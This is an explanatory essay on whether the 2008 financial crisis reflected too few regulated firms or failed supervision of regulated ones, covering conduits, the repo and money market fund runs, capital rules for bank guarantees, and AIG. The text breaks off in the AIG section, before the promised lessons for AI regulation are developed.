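# Was the 2008 financial crisis a failure to regulate enough firms or a failure to supervise those already regulated, and what follows for AI regulation?

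## The two explanations, and who was supervised in 2007

The 2008 financial crisis was a collapse of banks and credit markets in the United States and Europe. It began in the summer of 2007 with losses on American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit records) and peaked in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Governments rescued large banks, the insurer AIG and the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a deep recession followed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find the causes, concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Economists and officials still disagree about what would have prevented it.

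One explanation of the 2008 crisis is that too many firms were outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms and activities that a body of rules covers and those it does not. On this view, lenders, funds and sellers of derivatives did the work of banks without having to follow bank rules. The other explanation is that supervisors failed to oversee the firms already regulated. Citigroup, UBS and Northern Rock were all supervised banks, and all needed rescue. Governments deciding how to regulate AI developers face a similar choice between bringing more firms under the rules and examining the covered firms more closely.

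### How a bank fails

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones, so its depositors can ask for their money today even though its mortgages may take thirty years to repay. Timothy Geithner's *Causes of the Financial Crisis and the Case for Reform* (2010) explains the difficulty with a scene from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a banker tells a panicking depositor that his money is in the neighbours' houses. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank cannot pay, however good its loans are. Even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound can have good reason to withdraw early, because those who wait may get nothing.

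Capital is the owners' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before the bank's lenders do. A bank with $100 of assets and 3% capital can lose $3 before its lenders lose anything.

| | Before | After a 4% loss on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities | $100 | $96 |
| Owed to depositors and other lenders | $97 | $97 |
| Capital | $3 | −$1 |

The owners have lost everything and the bank owes more than it has. Smaller losses do harm too. A 1% loss leaves $2 of capital against $99 of assets. To get capital back to 3% of assets without raising new money, the bank must shrink its assets to about $67 by selling a third of them. If many banks sell the same assets at once, prices fall and they all lose more.

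A run can also cause the fatal loss by itself. If frightened lenders force the bank to sell a quarter of its assets quickly, at 16% below their value, it loses $4 even though no borrower has defaulted. Ben Bernanke (2010), who chaired the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, told the commission that a run may therefore blur the difference between an insolvent firm and one that is merely short of cash.

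Governments have made banking fairly stable with deposit insurance, emergency loans from central banks, and rules on capital and on easily sold assets. The insurance and loans encourage banks to take risks at someone else's expense, and the rules exist partly to offset that. The main rule, the capital requirement, makes banks fund a minimum share of their assets with their owners' money, after weighting each asset by an official estimate of its risk. Under an 8% requirement, a bank needs $8 of capital for $100 of loans at full weight, but only $1.60 at a weight of 20%. If the official estimate of risk is too low, a bank can obey the rule and still have less capital than the rule was meant to require.

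### Mortgages cut into slices

Traditionally, a bank made a mortgage and kept it. In securitization, the lender sells its mortgages to a legally separate vehicle, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. The share of American mortgages that stayed on bank balance sheets fell from 80% in 1980 to 35% in 2008, according to *Shadow Banking and Financial Instability*, a 2012 speech by Adair Turner, then chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA). The lender who chose the borrower no longer bore much of the loss if the borrower defaulted. Bernanke added that pay schemes rewarded lenders for the number of loans they made.

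The vehicle cuts its securities into slices that absorb losses in order. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages, and the vehicle issues a bottom slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a senior slice of $80 million. If the mortgages lose $10 million, the bottom slice loses all its value, the middle slice loses a third, and the senior slice loses nothing.

Middle slices were harder to sell, and one use for them was in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from other debts and cut into slices again. Suppose a CDO holds the middle slices of many mortgage pools, and the safest 70% of it is a super-senior slice, which takes losses last. If one pool in ten fails badly enough to wipe out its middle slice, the CDO loses 10% and the super-senior holders lose nothing. But if house prices fall everywhere, many middle slices can be wiped out at once,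 and the super-senior holders lose money once the CDO's losses exceed 30%.

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the middle slices | Loss on the CDO's super-senior slice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 33% | 5% |
| 15% | 67% | 52% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The super-senior slice looks perfectly safe over a wide range of losses, then loses value very fast. In the last row of the table, the senior slices of the original pools have still lost nothing.

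The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the securities firms that arranged CDOs increasingly kept the senior slices themselves, while other CDOs bought the middle slices and hedge funds bought the bottom ones. Risk was therefore spread less widely among investors than it was in theory. A holder who wanted protection could buy a credit default swap, a contract in which one party pays the other if a debt defaults.

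### Banking outside the banks

Shadow banking means funding long-term loans with short-term borrowing, as a bank does, but outside the rules and guarantees that apply to banks. A typical arrangement was the conduit, a legally separate entity, usually set up by a bank, that bought mortgage securities and other long-term assets. It paid for them by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, debt lasting days or weeks and backed by a pool of loans or securities. The sponsoring bank often gave a liquidity guarantee, promising to repay maturing paper if the conduit could not borrow again. Investment banks relied more on repo, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back.

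Geithner (2008), in *Reducing Systemic Risk in a Dynamic Financial System*, gave the sizes of several parts of the financial system in early 2007. Conduits and similar vehicles held about $2.2 trillion, one form of overnight repo financed $2.5 trillion in assets, hedge funds held $1.8 trillion, and the five big investment banks had balance sheets totalling $4 trillion. The whole American banking system had about $10 trillion in assets. Adding these figures together can count the same assets twice, once on an investment bank's balance sheet and again under the repo that funded them. Turner thought a single measure of the size of shadow banking was not very useful, for much the same reason.

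### Who oversaw what

Regulation is the written rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold. Supervision is the work of officials who examine particular firms, judge their risks and make them change. An examiner can check whether a bank meets its capital requirement partly by arithmetic, but needs judgement to decide that the bank's computers cannot keep track of what it is owed, and some willingness to argue to make the bank fix them.

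American oversight in 2007 depended heavily on a firm's legal form.

| Firm or activity | Overseer in 2007 | What the oversight covered |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for national banks; Federal Reserve or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), with the states, for others | Capital rules and regular examination; the Federal Reserve also oversaw parent companies |
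| Savings banks | Mainly the Office of Thrift Supervision | Capital rules and examination; some oversight of parent companies |
| Investment banks | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Rules for brokerage units; an opt-in programme for the largest parent companies |
| Insurers | State insurance regulators | Insurance units; the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw AIG's parent company because it owned a savings bank |
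| Money market funds | SEC | Investment rules, without a bank-style capital requirement |
| Conduits | No agency directly | Supervisors of the sponsoring bank could examine its guarantees |
| Over-the-counter derivatives (traded privately, off exchanges) | No agency for the market as a whole | Bank supervisors examined the banks that traded them |
| Banks in Britain | FSA | Rules and supervision under one agency |
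| Banks in Switzerland | Swiss Federal Banking Commission | Rules and supervision under one agency |

Even in the top row, supervision was divided among agencies. A 1999 law required the Federal Reserve, when it supervised a banking group, to defer as far as possible to the agency responsible for each subsidiary. Bernanke said this made it hard for any single regulator to see the whole of a large group.

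### The case that too much lay outside

Bernanke argued that the financial system should have been able to survive the losses on subprime mortgages. Americans owed a little over $1 trillion on these mortgages, and world stock markets fairly often gain or lose as much in one day as all the subprime losses up to the time he spoke. He argued that the financial system magnified the losses, and he attributed much of this to shadow banks' reliance on short-term borrowing. Investors began withdrawing that funding in the run of August 2007. No agency limited how much conduits, many mortgage companies and other shadow banks could borrow, or required them to hold safe assets. These firms also did not have to report their positions, so officials had too little information when the trouble started.

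His best example is a hypothetical supervisor who does the job well. If that supervisor had noticed the conduits in 2006 and tried to restrict them, each sponsoring bank could have replied, correctly, that its own conduit was too small to endanger the bank. The danger came from many conduits at many banks, some of them overseas, and no agency had authority over a risk of that kind.

Geithner called the failure to provide legal authority over this parallel system "a principal cause of the crisis". The Federal Reserve could not set capital requirements for the independent investment banks, AIG or the hundreds of finance companies that competed with banks. He also argued that the rules on banks were costly enough to push business towards firms with lighter rules. If he is right, stricter supervision of banks alone will move some risk elsewhere, so a list of the banks that failed is not enough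 to refute the perimeter explanation.

If the problem was that too few firms were regulated, the remedy is to cover more of them. In *Regulatory reform*, Bernanke (2009) asked Congress for effective supervision of every systemically important firm "whether or not the firm owns a bank". In Britain, the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009) recommended that coverage follow "economic substance not legal form". Under its proposals, authorities would gather information on all significant unregulated institutions and could extend capital and liquidity rules to any that became bank-like enough to threaten stability.

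None of these three men held the simplest version of the explanation. Bernanke's testimony includes a section on powers that regulators had but used too weakly. He also said that hedge funds, which were outside the rules and had worried people for years, generally did not contribute much to the crisis. Turner gave more weight to their forced sales in late 2008. Geithner said in 2008 that capital requirements for hedge funds were neither desirable nor feasible, and preferred to restrain the funds through the regulated banks that lent to them. Turner called shadow banking "deeply intertwined" with ordinary banking and pointed out that much of Europe's crisis came from old-fashioned property lending that banks kept on their own books.

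All three also had a stake in the answer. Before the crisis, Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve and Geithner ran its New York branch, which supervised some of the largest banking groups. They look better if the law denied them the powers they needed than if they failed to use the powers they had. Their account could still be right, but they are probably more reliable when they admit failure than when they blame a lack of powers.

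### The case that supervision failed inside

In *The Shadow Banking Charade*, Melanie Fein (2013) argued that a shadow banking system outside the banks was largely a myth, and that the trouble grew "right under the nose of regulators". Banks sponsored the conduits, guaranteed their commercial paper, dominated the repo market and managed about half of all money market funds. Regulators had approved and praised these activities, and the largest banks had teams of examiners on their premises all year. In 2005 the Comptroller of the Currency listed identifying risks to the entire national banking system among its major goals.

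Fein had been a senior counsel to the Federal Reserve Board. By 2013 she was in private practice, with clients that included banks and mutual funds, and her paper opposes a plan to impose bank-like capital requirements on money market funds. Her evidence on conduits is nonetheless strong, though her evidence on investment banks is weaker. She wrote that all the major American securities dealers belonged to banking groups. That was true in 2013, but her own footnote shows that the big independent firms stayed outside such groups until 2008, when they joined one or failed.

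James Barth, Caprio and Levine (2014), in *Misdiagnosis*, made a broader case and said less about shadow banks. They found little or no evidence that gaps between agencies were decisive. Real estate made up nearly half of the assets of FDIC-insured institutions in 2007, roughly $7 trillion, and regulators needed no new powers to learn that. Britain, Ireland and Iceland each had a single regulator for the whole financial system and still failed to act on clear signs of excessive risk.

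Their most striking figures come from the FDIC's own reviews of failed banks. In about 80% of the failures, inspectors had identified the fatal problems years earlier. Where inspectors found material weaknesses, the agency failed to take prompt corrective action about 95% of the time, although a 1991 law required it to. The reviews cover only failed banks, so they leave out any bank where an examiner found the same weakness and got it fixed. Bernanke also told the commission that failures of smaller, less connected firms had not substantially affected the stability of the whole system. The reviews are therefore good evidence that supervisors often knew about problems and delayed acting, but weaker evidence that these delays caused the wider collapse.

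Barth and colleagues made the same argument against the Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform law of 2010, which gave wider powers to nearly the same agencies. They thought that its main provisions would have changed little if Congress had passed them ten years earlier. They also warned that regulating more firms has a drawback, since investors who believe that an official is watching a firm monitor it less themselves.

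### Three questions to ask of each failure

Both sides accept that there were gaps and that supervisors were sometimes passive. They differ over which mattered more, and the only way to make progress on that is to go through the failures separately. Three questions sort them:

1. Was the firm or activity outside the rules?
2. Was it inside, under a rule that demanded too little?
3. Was it inside, with a supervisor who had the power and the information and did not act?

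If the firms that failed were outside the regulatory perimeter, that supports extending it. If their supervisors had the power and information to act but did not, that suggests extending it would hand more firms to officials who were not using the powers they had. Supervisors who lacked either power or information are a different problem, and whether the SEC had enough power over investment banks is disputed. Bernanke described its programme for them as an opt-in arrangement without the force of a statute, while Barth and colleagues cited the SEC's inspector general as finding that the agency had the authority it needed.

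Neither explanation covers weak rules. Suppose a bank holds super-senior CDO slices at a very low risk weight. Regulating more firms would not help, since the bank is already regulated, and an examiner who checks compliance would find that the bank complies. A bold examiner might demand more capital anyway, but would have to argue against the official estimate of the risk. The rule itself has to change. Barth and colleagues added that such a rule can also create danger, because if the weights favour one kind of asset, many banks will buy it and all be exposed to the same shock.

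Both camps have cited this kind of failure as evidence for their view. Geithner pointed to capital requirements that encouraged banks to shift risk into the parallel system. Barth and colleagues pointed to a 1996 Federal Reserve decision that let banks hold less capital against assets they had insured with credit default swaps, and they blamed the people in charge for leaving it in place. Money market funds are similarly hard to assign to either explanation. They were heavily regulated, as Fein said, but their rules did not require capital to absorb a loss, and they suffered runs after Lehman failed.

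In mortgage lending, it can be unclear which firms counted as outside regulation. Many subprime lenders were beyond the reach of bank supervisors, but the Federal Reserve could have set lending standards for them and did not. The commission's report, quoted in ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, called the Fed "the one entity empowered to do so".

Conduits raise the same difficulty. Thiemann's *The Growth of Shadow Banking* describes them as regulatory arbitrage, arranging the same risk in a different legal form so that lighter rules apply. Whether this was profitable depended on national regulators, who had to decide whether to bring each new bank practice under the capital rules. They worried that strictness would put their own banks at a disadvantage abroad. The capital rules covered the bank that guaranteed a conduit's paper but not the conduit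 itself, so the three questions have to be asked about each separately.

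## Runs on lending outside the banks, and the bank guarantees behind it

By July 2007 conduits owed investors about $1.3 trillion in asset-backed commercial paper, the largest instrument in the American money market. Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, came to about $940 billion. The conduits' assets typically took three to five years to mature, while most of their paper fell due within 30 days, so a conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which take cash from companies and households, promise to return it on demand, and may buy only highly rated short-term debt.

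### The run of August 2007

American mortgage defaults had been rising all year, but the run on conduits began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. The bank said that trading in parts of the market had dried up, and that it could not value certain assets "regardless of their quality or credit rating".

Managers of money market funds now had reason to worry about any conduit with similar assets. They could get out without selling anything, by taking the cash when their paper matured and not buying more. The conduit then had to replace that money by offering a higher interest rate, selling long-term assets into a market with few buyers, or calling on its sponsoring bank's guarantee. Each fund that left made the conduit more dependent on the remaining funds, which could leave just as easily.

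Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, tracked the run using daily prices and weekly volumes. Before the announcement, conduits paid about 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more for overnight money than the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to each other. Within a day they were paying 150 basis points more. For a conduit with $10 billion of overnight paper, the increase added nearly $400,000 a day in interest. Many investors would not lend even at that price. Outstanding paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The average maturity of the paper fell from 32 days to 15, so the conduits that survived had to go back to investors about twice as often.

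### Was there also a run on repo?

Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, argued that the central event of the crisis was a run on repo. A repo lender usually protects itself by lending less than the security is worth, and the gap is called the haircut. A loan of $80 against a $100 security has a haircut of 20%. If a lender that had been willing to lend the full $100 raises the haircut to 20%, the borrower must find $20 elsewhere, just as a bank must when a depositor withdraws $20.

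Gorton and Metrick's index of average haircuts, which excludes Treasury securities, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Lenders stopped accepting some kinds of securities altogether, which amounts to a haircut of 100%. As an example, Gorton and Metrick took a repo market of $10 trillion, in which an average haircut of 20% would leave borrowers $2 trillion short. Borrowers would then have to sell securities to raise the money, which would push prices down and lead lenders to demand still larger haircuts.

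The argument would help to explain how losses on subprime mortgages spread to assets unrelated to housing. Gorton and Metrick examined prices for 392 securitized bonds and related assets, and found that prices of the non-subprime assets moved with a measure of how much banks feared lending to one another, not with an index of subprime values. They claimed only a correlation.

Their evidence was about prices and haircuts, however, and nobody had good figures for the quantity of repo lending. In *Sizing Up Repo*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) collected about 16,000 repo loans from the regulatory filings of the 20 largest families of money market funds. They added survey data on securities lenders, which lend out shares and bonds, take cash as collateral, and invest the cash. They used these data to estimate how much of the short-term funding for private asset-backed securities (those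 issued without the backing of a government housing agency) had come through repo.

| Short-term funding of private asset-backed securities | Mid-2007 | Fall by mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed commercial paper | $1,173 billion | $662 billion |
| Direct purchases by money market funds and securities lenders | $745 billion | roughly $550 billion |
| Repo loans from the same two groups | $196 billion | $182 billion |

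Repo on these securities almost disappeared, as one would expect in a run. But it had funded only about 4% of them to begin with, and commercial paper fell by more than three times as much. The timing also fits poorly with Gorton and Metrick's account, because repo lending against private asset-backed securities kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, seven months after the run on conduits had begun.

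Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $1 from one dealer, which borrows it from a second dealer, which borrows it from a money market fund, all against the same Treasury bond. The repo loans total $3, but only $1 came from outside. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted the $1 because they wanted to know how much outside money left. Gorton and Metrick defended the larger figure, arguing that in a run the first dealer cannot instantly get its cash back from the hedge fund. That is a fair point about the danger to a particular dealer, but $10 trillion is still not a good measure of what could be withdrawn from the whole system, especially since the collateral that money market funds accepted was mostly Treasury and agency debt, and they went on accepting it.

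The losses of repo funding were also very uneven, falling mainly on the dealers that had relied most on private collateral, among them Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. The dealers that relied on it most also borrowed most heavily from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not tell how far the loss of repo caused these firms' trouble, because an already weak dealer may have no other way to borrow.

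Their data cover a little over half of the repo money coming in from outside, and none of the loans between dealers and hedge funds, where Gorton and Metrick had observed the rising haircuts. Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2020), in *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, tried to make up for the missing data on quantities by looking at the collateral that firms brought to the Federal Reserve's emergency facilities. They found that a security's haircut was related to how likely firms were to bring it there. They read this as evidence of a run in quantities as well as prices, but described the wider debate as unsettled.

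Current evidence suggests that the run on commercial paper was larger and came earlier than the run on repo, which mainly endangered a few large dealers. This affects the argument about the regulatory perimeter because different firms were exposed in each market. The dealers that depended on repo were mostly investment banks overseen by the SEC, while commercial banks provided most of the guarantees behind commercial paper.

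### The run on the money market funds

In September 2008 investors ran on the money market funds themselves. The SEC had regulated these funds for decades, and its rules contributed to the problem. A fund could keep paying out $1 a share as long as its assets were worth at least 99.5 cents a share. Suppose a fund with 1,000 shares and $1,000 loses $4. Each share is now worth 99.6 cents, but the fund still pays $1. If the holders of 500 shares leave, they take $500, and the other 500 shares have only $496 behind them, or 99.2 cents each. The remaining shareholders bear the whole $4 loss, and the fund must now cut its share price, which the industry calls "breaking the buck".

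Money market funds had no capital of their own, so they relied on their sponsors, the companies that managed them, to cover losses voluntarily. *Money Market Fund Reform Options* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 2010) explains that sponsors did not promise this in advance because a formal promise might have obliged them to put the fund on their own balance sheets and, if they were banks, to hold capital against it. Investors relied instead on sponsors' long record of rescuing funds. When debt issued by one kind of conduit lost value in 2007, dozens of funds faced losses, and one sponsor bought more than $5 billion of securities from its own fund to stop a run.

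The Reserve Primary Fund had $62 billion of assets and no sponsor rich enough to do that. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic*, the fund had told investors in an annual update that it did not buy commercial paper, then put half its assets into such paper. A portfolio manager told the commission he had assumed that the government would rescue Lehman Brothers, as it had helped rescue Bear Stearns. When Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September, the fund held $785 million of its debt. That was 1.3% of the fund, but more than twice the loss it could absorb without cutting its share price. Investors asked for about $40 billion back in two days, and on 16 September the fund announced a share price of 97 cents.

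The run then spread to funds that held no Lehman debt. Investors could see this in the funds' regular disclosures, but feared that others would leave first. In one week they withdrew about $310 billion, or 15% of the total, from the funds that lent to private borrowers. Over the month, institutions accounted for more than 90% of the net withdrawals. To raise cash, the funds cut their holdings of commercial paper by about $170 billion, and ordinary companies that used it to pay wages and suppliers had trouble borrowing. On 19 September the Treasury offered to guarantee the funds' shares, and the Federal Reserve offered banks loans to buy asset-backed commercial paper from them. Withdrawals fell to about $65 billion the following week.

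The SEC's rules gave investors a reason to leave early and required no capital, so this run is best classified as a failure of rules that demanded too little. In nearly every case the funds' investors got their money out, but only because sponsors, and then the Treasury, backed promises for which nobody had set money aside.

### Who paid for the conduits' losses

The conduits' losses also fell on their sponsors, though here the promises were usually in writing. Acharya and colleagues gathered the credit-rating reports on all 938 conduits that Moody's rated between January 2001 and December 2009. Market participants confirmed that these were effectively all the conduits. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1,236 billion of paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of it by value. Investment banks, which are prominent in accounts of shadow banking, sponsored less than 1%.

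Sponsors offered investors four kinds of guarantee, and they differed in how much protection they gave.

| Guarantee | What it covered | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share of paper in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The sponsor repays maturing paper whatever the assets are worth | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | The sponsor repays maturing paper unless the assets are in default | 61% | 0% |
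| Extendible notes | Similar to a liquidity guarantee, but the conduit may delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | Similar to a liquidity guarantee, but the vehicle also issues longer-term debt without a guarantee | 7% | 16.6% |

In practice, liquidity guarantees protected investors from the risk that the assets would go bad, even though the bank did not have to pay once the assets were in default. The contracts usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or, for unrated assets, a rise in late payments past a set level. Both take months, whereas half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. An investor who saw trouble coming could wait for the paper to mature and collect the full amount, leaving the bank with assets it had bought for more than they were now worth.

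Investors seem to have understood this. After 9 August, conduits with liquidity guarantees did not lose detectably more funding than those with credit guarantees. The commercial paper of conduits with either of the weaker guarantees shrank by about half relative to theirs. Differences in the conduits' assets and sponsors explain some of the gap in interest rates, but not the gap in volumes.

Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of the defaulted paper had a liquidity or credit guarantee. Acharya and colleagues could not observe the losses on the conduits' assets, so they assumed rates of 5% and 15%. At those rates, sponsors of all kinds lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, including $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion at commercial banks. Outside investors lost between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. The totals depend on the assumed rates,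 and one bank, State Street, announced a pre-tax loss on its conduits equal to about 23% of their assets. The split between sponsors and investors is more certain, because it depends on which conduits repaid their paper.

Share prices give some independent support for this. Among 88 large American and European banks, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less between 8 and 10 August than shares in a bank with no conduits. Over the whole of August the difference was 2.3 points. Conduit exposure had no significant relationship with share returns in any month from January to July, so investors were probably not reacting to some older weakness in these banks.

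The guarantees were fatal for a few small banks. Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional public bank, had $1.3 billion of core capital and sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of commercial paper, so a loss of about 10% on the conduits' assets would have wiped it out. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August 2007, eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement. Larger sponsors, including Citigroup with $93 billion of conduit paper, could survive the losses but were weaker for the rest of the crisis.

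### How regulators priced the guarantee

American regulators treated a credit guarantee as equivalent to owning the assets and required the same capital for both. They required no capital for a liquidity guarantee, reasoning that it covered a temporary shortage of cash and not a loss. Banks then designed liquidity guarantees that also covered losses. Banks were open about the advantage. Moody's explained in a 2003 guide that a bank making a loan directly would have to hold capital against it, while a conduit could provide the same financing without extra capital.

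Regulators came close to ending this arrangement. The energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts in vehicles built much like conduits, went bankrupt in 2001. In response, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, reviewed all such vehicles. In January 2003 it told sponsors to bring conduits onto their balance sheets, and in December it issued a clearer version of the rule. Since capital requirements apply to assets on the balance sheet, this meant banks might have to hold full capital against everything in their conduits.

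In July 2004 the four federal banking agencies let banks permanently leave conduit assets out of the calculation of risk-weighted assets, even where accounting rules put those assets on the balance sheet. They set a conversion factor of 10% for liquidity guarantees, so a bank had to treat a tenth of the guaranteed amount as a loan. The table shows the calculation for $10 billion of assets at full risk weight, with a capital requirement of 8%.

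| | Assets on the bank's balance sheet | Liquidity guarantee before the 2004 rule | Liquidity guarantee after the 2004 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that counts for the requirement | $10 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| Capital required | $800 million | $0 | $80 million |
| Capital left after a 5% loss ($500 million) | $300 million | −$500 million | −$420 million |
| Capital left after a 15% loss ($1.5 billion) | −$700 million | −$1.5 billion | −$1.42 billion |

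A negative figure is a loss the bank must meet from capital it holds against its other business. The $80 million is a maximum, because assets with a lower risk weight require less capital. Even the full $800 million would not have covered a 15% loss, and Acharya and colleagues accepted that an ordinary capital charge would not have been enough in the worst cases.

American banks also had to meet a cruder test, the leverage requirement, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, so a conduit on the balance sheet counted in full. But the accounting rule let a sponsor keep a conduit off its balance sheet if it sold the conduit's expected loss to somebody else. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs, and on past experience both looked small. Most large American banks used this exception, and one industry estimate put the notes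 sold for this purpose at about 0.1% of conduit assets. At that rate, a bank could take a $10 billion conduit off its balance sheet by selling $10 million of notes, while its guarantee still exposed it to nearly all of the loss in a bad year.

European banks reached the same position by a different route. Around 2005, new international accounting standards put conduits on the banks' balance sheets, but most European regulators still left them out when calculating capital requirements. By 2007, some European banks had adopted revised international capital rules, which raised the charge on a liquidity guarantee, but only to 20% of the charge for owning the assets.

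### Whether the cheap guarantee caused the growth of conduits

Banks might have set up conduits for other reasons, such as serving customers or earning fees from investors who wanted safe short-term paper, but the history gives some reason to suspect the capital rules. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started again in late 2004, after the agencies' decision. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks then grew from about $500 billion to about $900 billion by July 2007. Liquidity guarantees from mortgage lenders and other sponsors, which did not face the same capital rules, did not grow similarly. On its own this would not prove much, because the housing boom was also speeding up in 2004 and the agencies had raised the charge slightly, from nothing to a tenth of the full amount. But banks were now certain that it would not rise to the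 full amount.

Acharya and colleagues therefore compared banks with one another. If banks used conduits to save capital, those with the least capital should have used them most. The comparison covered 126 American and European banks, each with more than $50 billion in assets, from 2000 to 2006. It measured capital as equity divided by total assets. The official risk-weighted ratio is less useful here, since banks manage it closely and conduits were one way to keep it looking healthy. On average, a bank's paper with liquidity guarantees equaled 25% of its equity. That figure was about 10 percentage points lower for banks whose capital was 2.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample. The official ratio was only weakly related to the amount of guaranteed paper, and that relationship could have been chance.

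They ran the same test on credit guarantees, which gave investors much the same protection but saved no capital, and found no relationship. This helps rule out the possibility that banks with little capital used conduits for reasons other than saving capital. But large banks seldom used credit guarantees, and with so few cases a real relationship would be harder to detect.

The evidence from Spain and Portugal is closer to an experiment. Regulators in both countries required banks to hold the same capital against assets in a conduit as against assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. The two countries may differ from the rest of Europe in many other ways. But Spanish banks could have bought the same American mortgage securities that German and British conduits were buying, so it is hard to attribute the absence of conduits to the banks' investment preferences.

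The profits were also too small to cover the cost of a full capital charge. The few banks that reported the income separately earned about 10 basis points a year on their conduits. If investors want 5 percentage points more for providing a bank's capital than for lending to it safely, capital of 8% costs an extra 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 40 basis points, a year. A conduit with full capital behind it would therefore have lost about 30 basis points a year. Acharya and colleagues concluded that a full charge would most probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits.

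That calculation depends on the assets carrying full risk weight. Many conduits held top-rated securities. Under a rule that weighted those at 20%, the capital would be 1.6% of assets and the extra cost only 8 basis points, so a conduit earning 10 basis points would still have made a little money. A proper charge for the guarantee would therefore have stopped conduits that held ordinary loans, but to stop those that held top-rated mortgage securities, regulators would probably have had to correct the risk weights as well.

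There is good evidence that much of the lending outside the regulatory perimeter was there because bank regulators required banks to hold little capital against the guarantees behind it. This undermines the simplest case for a wider perimeter. Bernanke's imaginary supervisor, who noticed the conduits in 2006 but had no authority over the combined risk, was dealing with one bank at a time. Two years earlier, however, four agencies had written a single rule for the conduit guarantees of every American bank, savings bank and banking group. They could have set the conversion factor at 100% without a new law or a new agency, and both the accounting dispute and the rating agencies' publications had shown them what the guarantees were for. After July 2004, examiners who objected to a particular conduit would have been challenging their own agency's rule.

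Bernanke's point applies even more strongly across borders. American sponsors accounted for only $492 billion of the $1,236 billion of conduit paper, and German and British sponsors together for about $400 billion. A full charge in the United States alone would have left conduits with foreign sponsors in place, still buying American mortgages, and might have shifted some of the American banks' business to them. Thiemann found that fear of losing business to foreign competitors influenced the national regulators.

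Banks did not sponsor every conduit. About a quarter of the paper came from conduits with other sponsors, chiefly mortgage lenders and specialist finance firms, and these were the most likely to fail. By the end of 2008, 15.3% of the paper sponsored by mortgage lenders was in default, compared with 0.6% for commercial banks. Some of these sponsors bought their guarantees from other financial institutions, so a better bank rule would have reached a few of them indirectly, but only extending regulation to more firms would have helped with the rest.

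A similar gap existed inside banking groups. Many groups owned both a bank, which faced capital rules and regular examination, and a mortgage company, which faced much less of either. In *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2016), Yuliya Demyanyk of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Elena Loutskina found that the groups used their mortgage companies to lend to borrowers with lower credit scores and incomes, who defaulted more often. They concluded that the existing bank rules could have limited the decline in lending standards if regulators had applied them to every kind of lender. The perimeter explanation fits this case better than it fits conduits, since the mortgage companies were under lighter rules. But the Federal Reserve oversaw the whole group, including the subsidiary that made the riskier loans.

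## AIG, Bear Stearns and Lehman: unregulated contracts and supervisors in name

The argument that too few firms were regulated looks strongest for AIG and the American investment banks. AIG sold protection on mortgage securities through contracts that Congress had exempted from regulation, and Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were not under bank rules. But the Office of Thrift Supervision officially supervised the whole AIG group, and the SEC did the same for Bear Stearns and Lehman.

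### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG was an insurer with about $1 trillion of assets. Roughly a tenth of that belonged to a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. AIG guaranteed all the subsidiary's contracts, so customers relied on the parent's credit rating, which was the highest possible until 2005. Insurers must set aside reserves against losses on the policies they sell. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explained, this rule did not apply to credit default swaps because they were not legally insurance, and Financial Products set aside nothing in case the debts it covered fell in value.

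McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, used the company's accounts to show what the swaps covered at the end of 2007.

| Debt covered by AIG's swaps | Amount |
|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion |
| Prime residential mortgages | $149 billion |
| Corporate debt and securities backed by corporate loans | $70 billion |
| CDOs backed by a mixture of assets, many of them mortgages | $78 billion |
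| Total | $527 billion |

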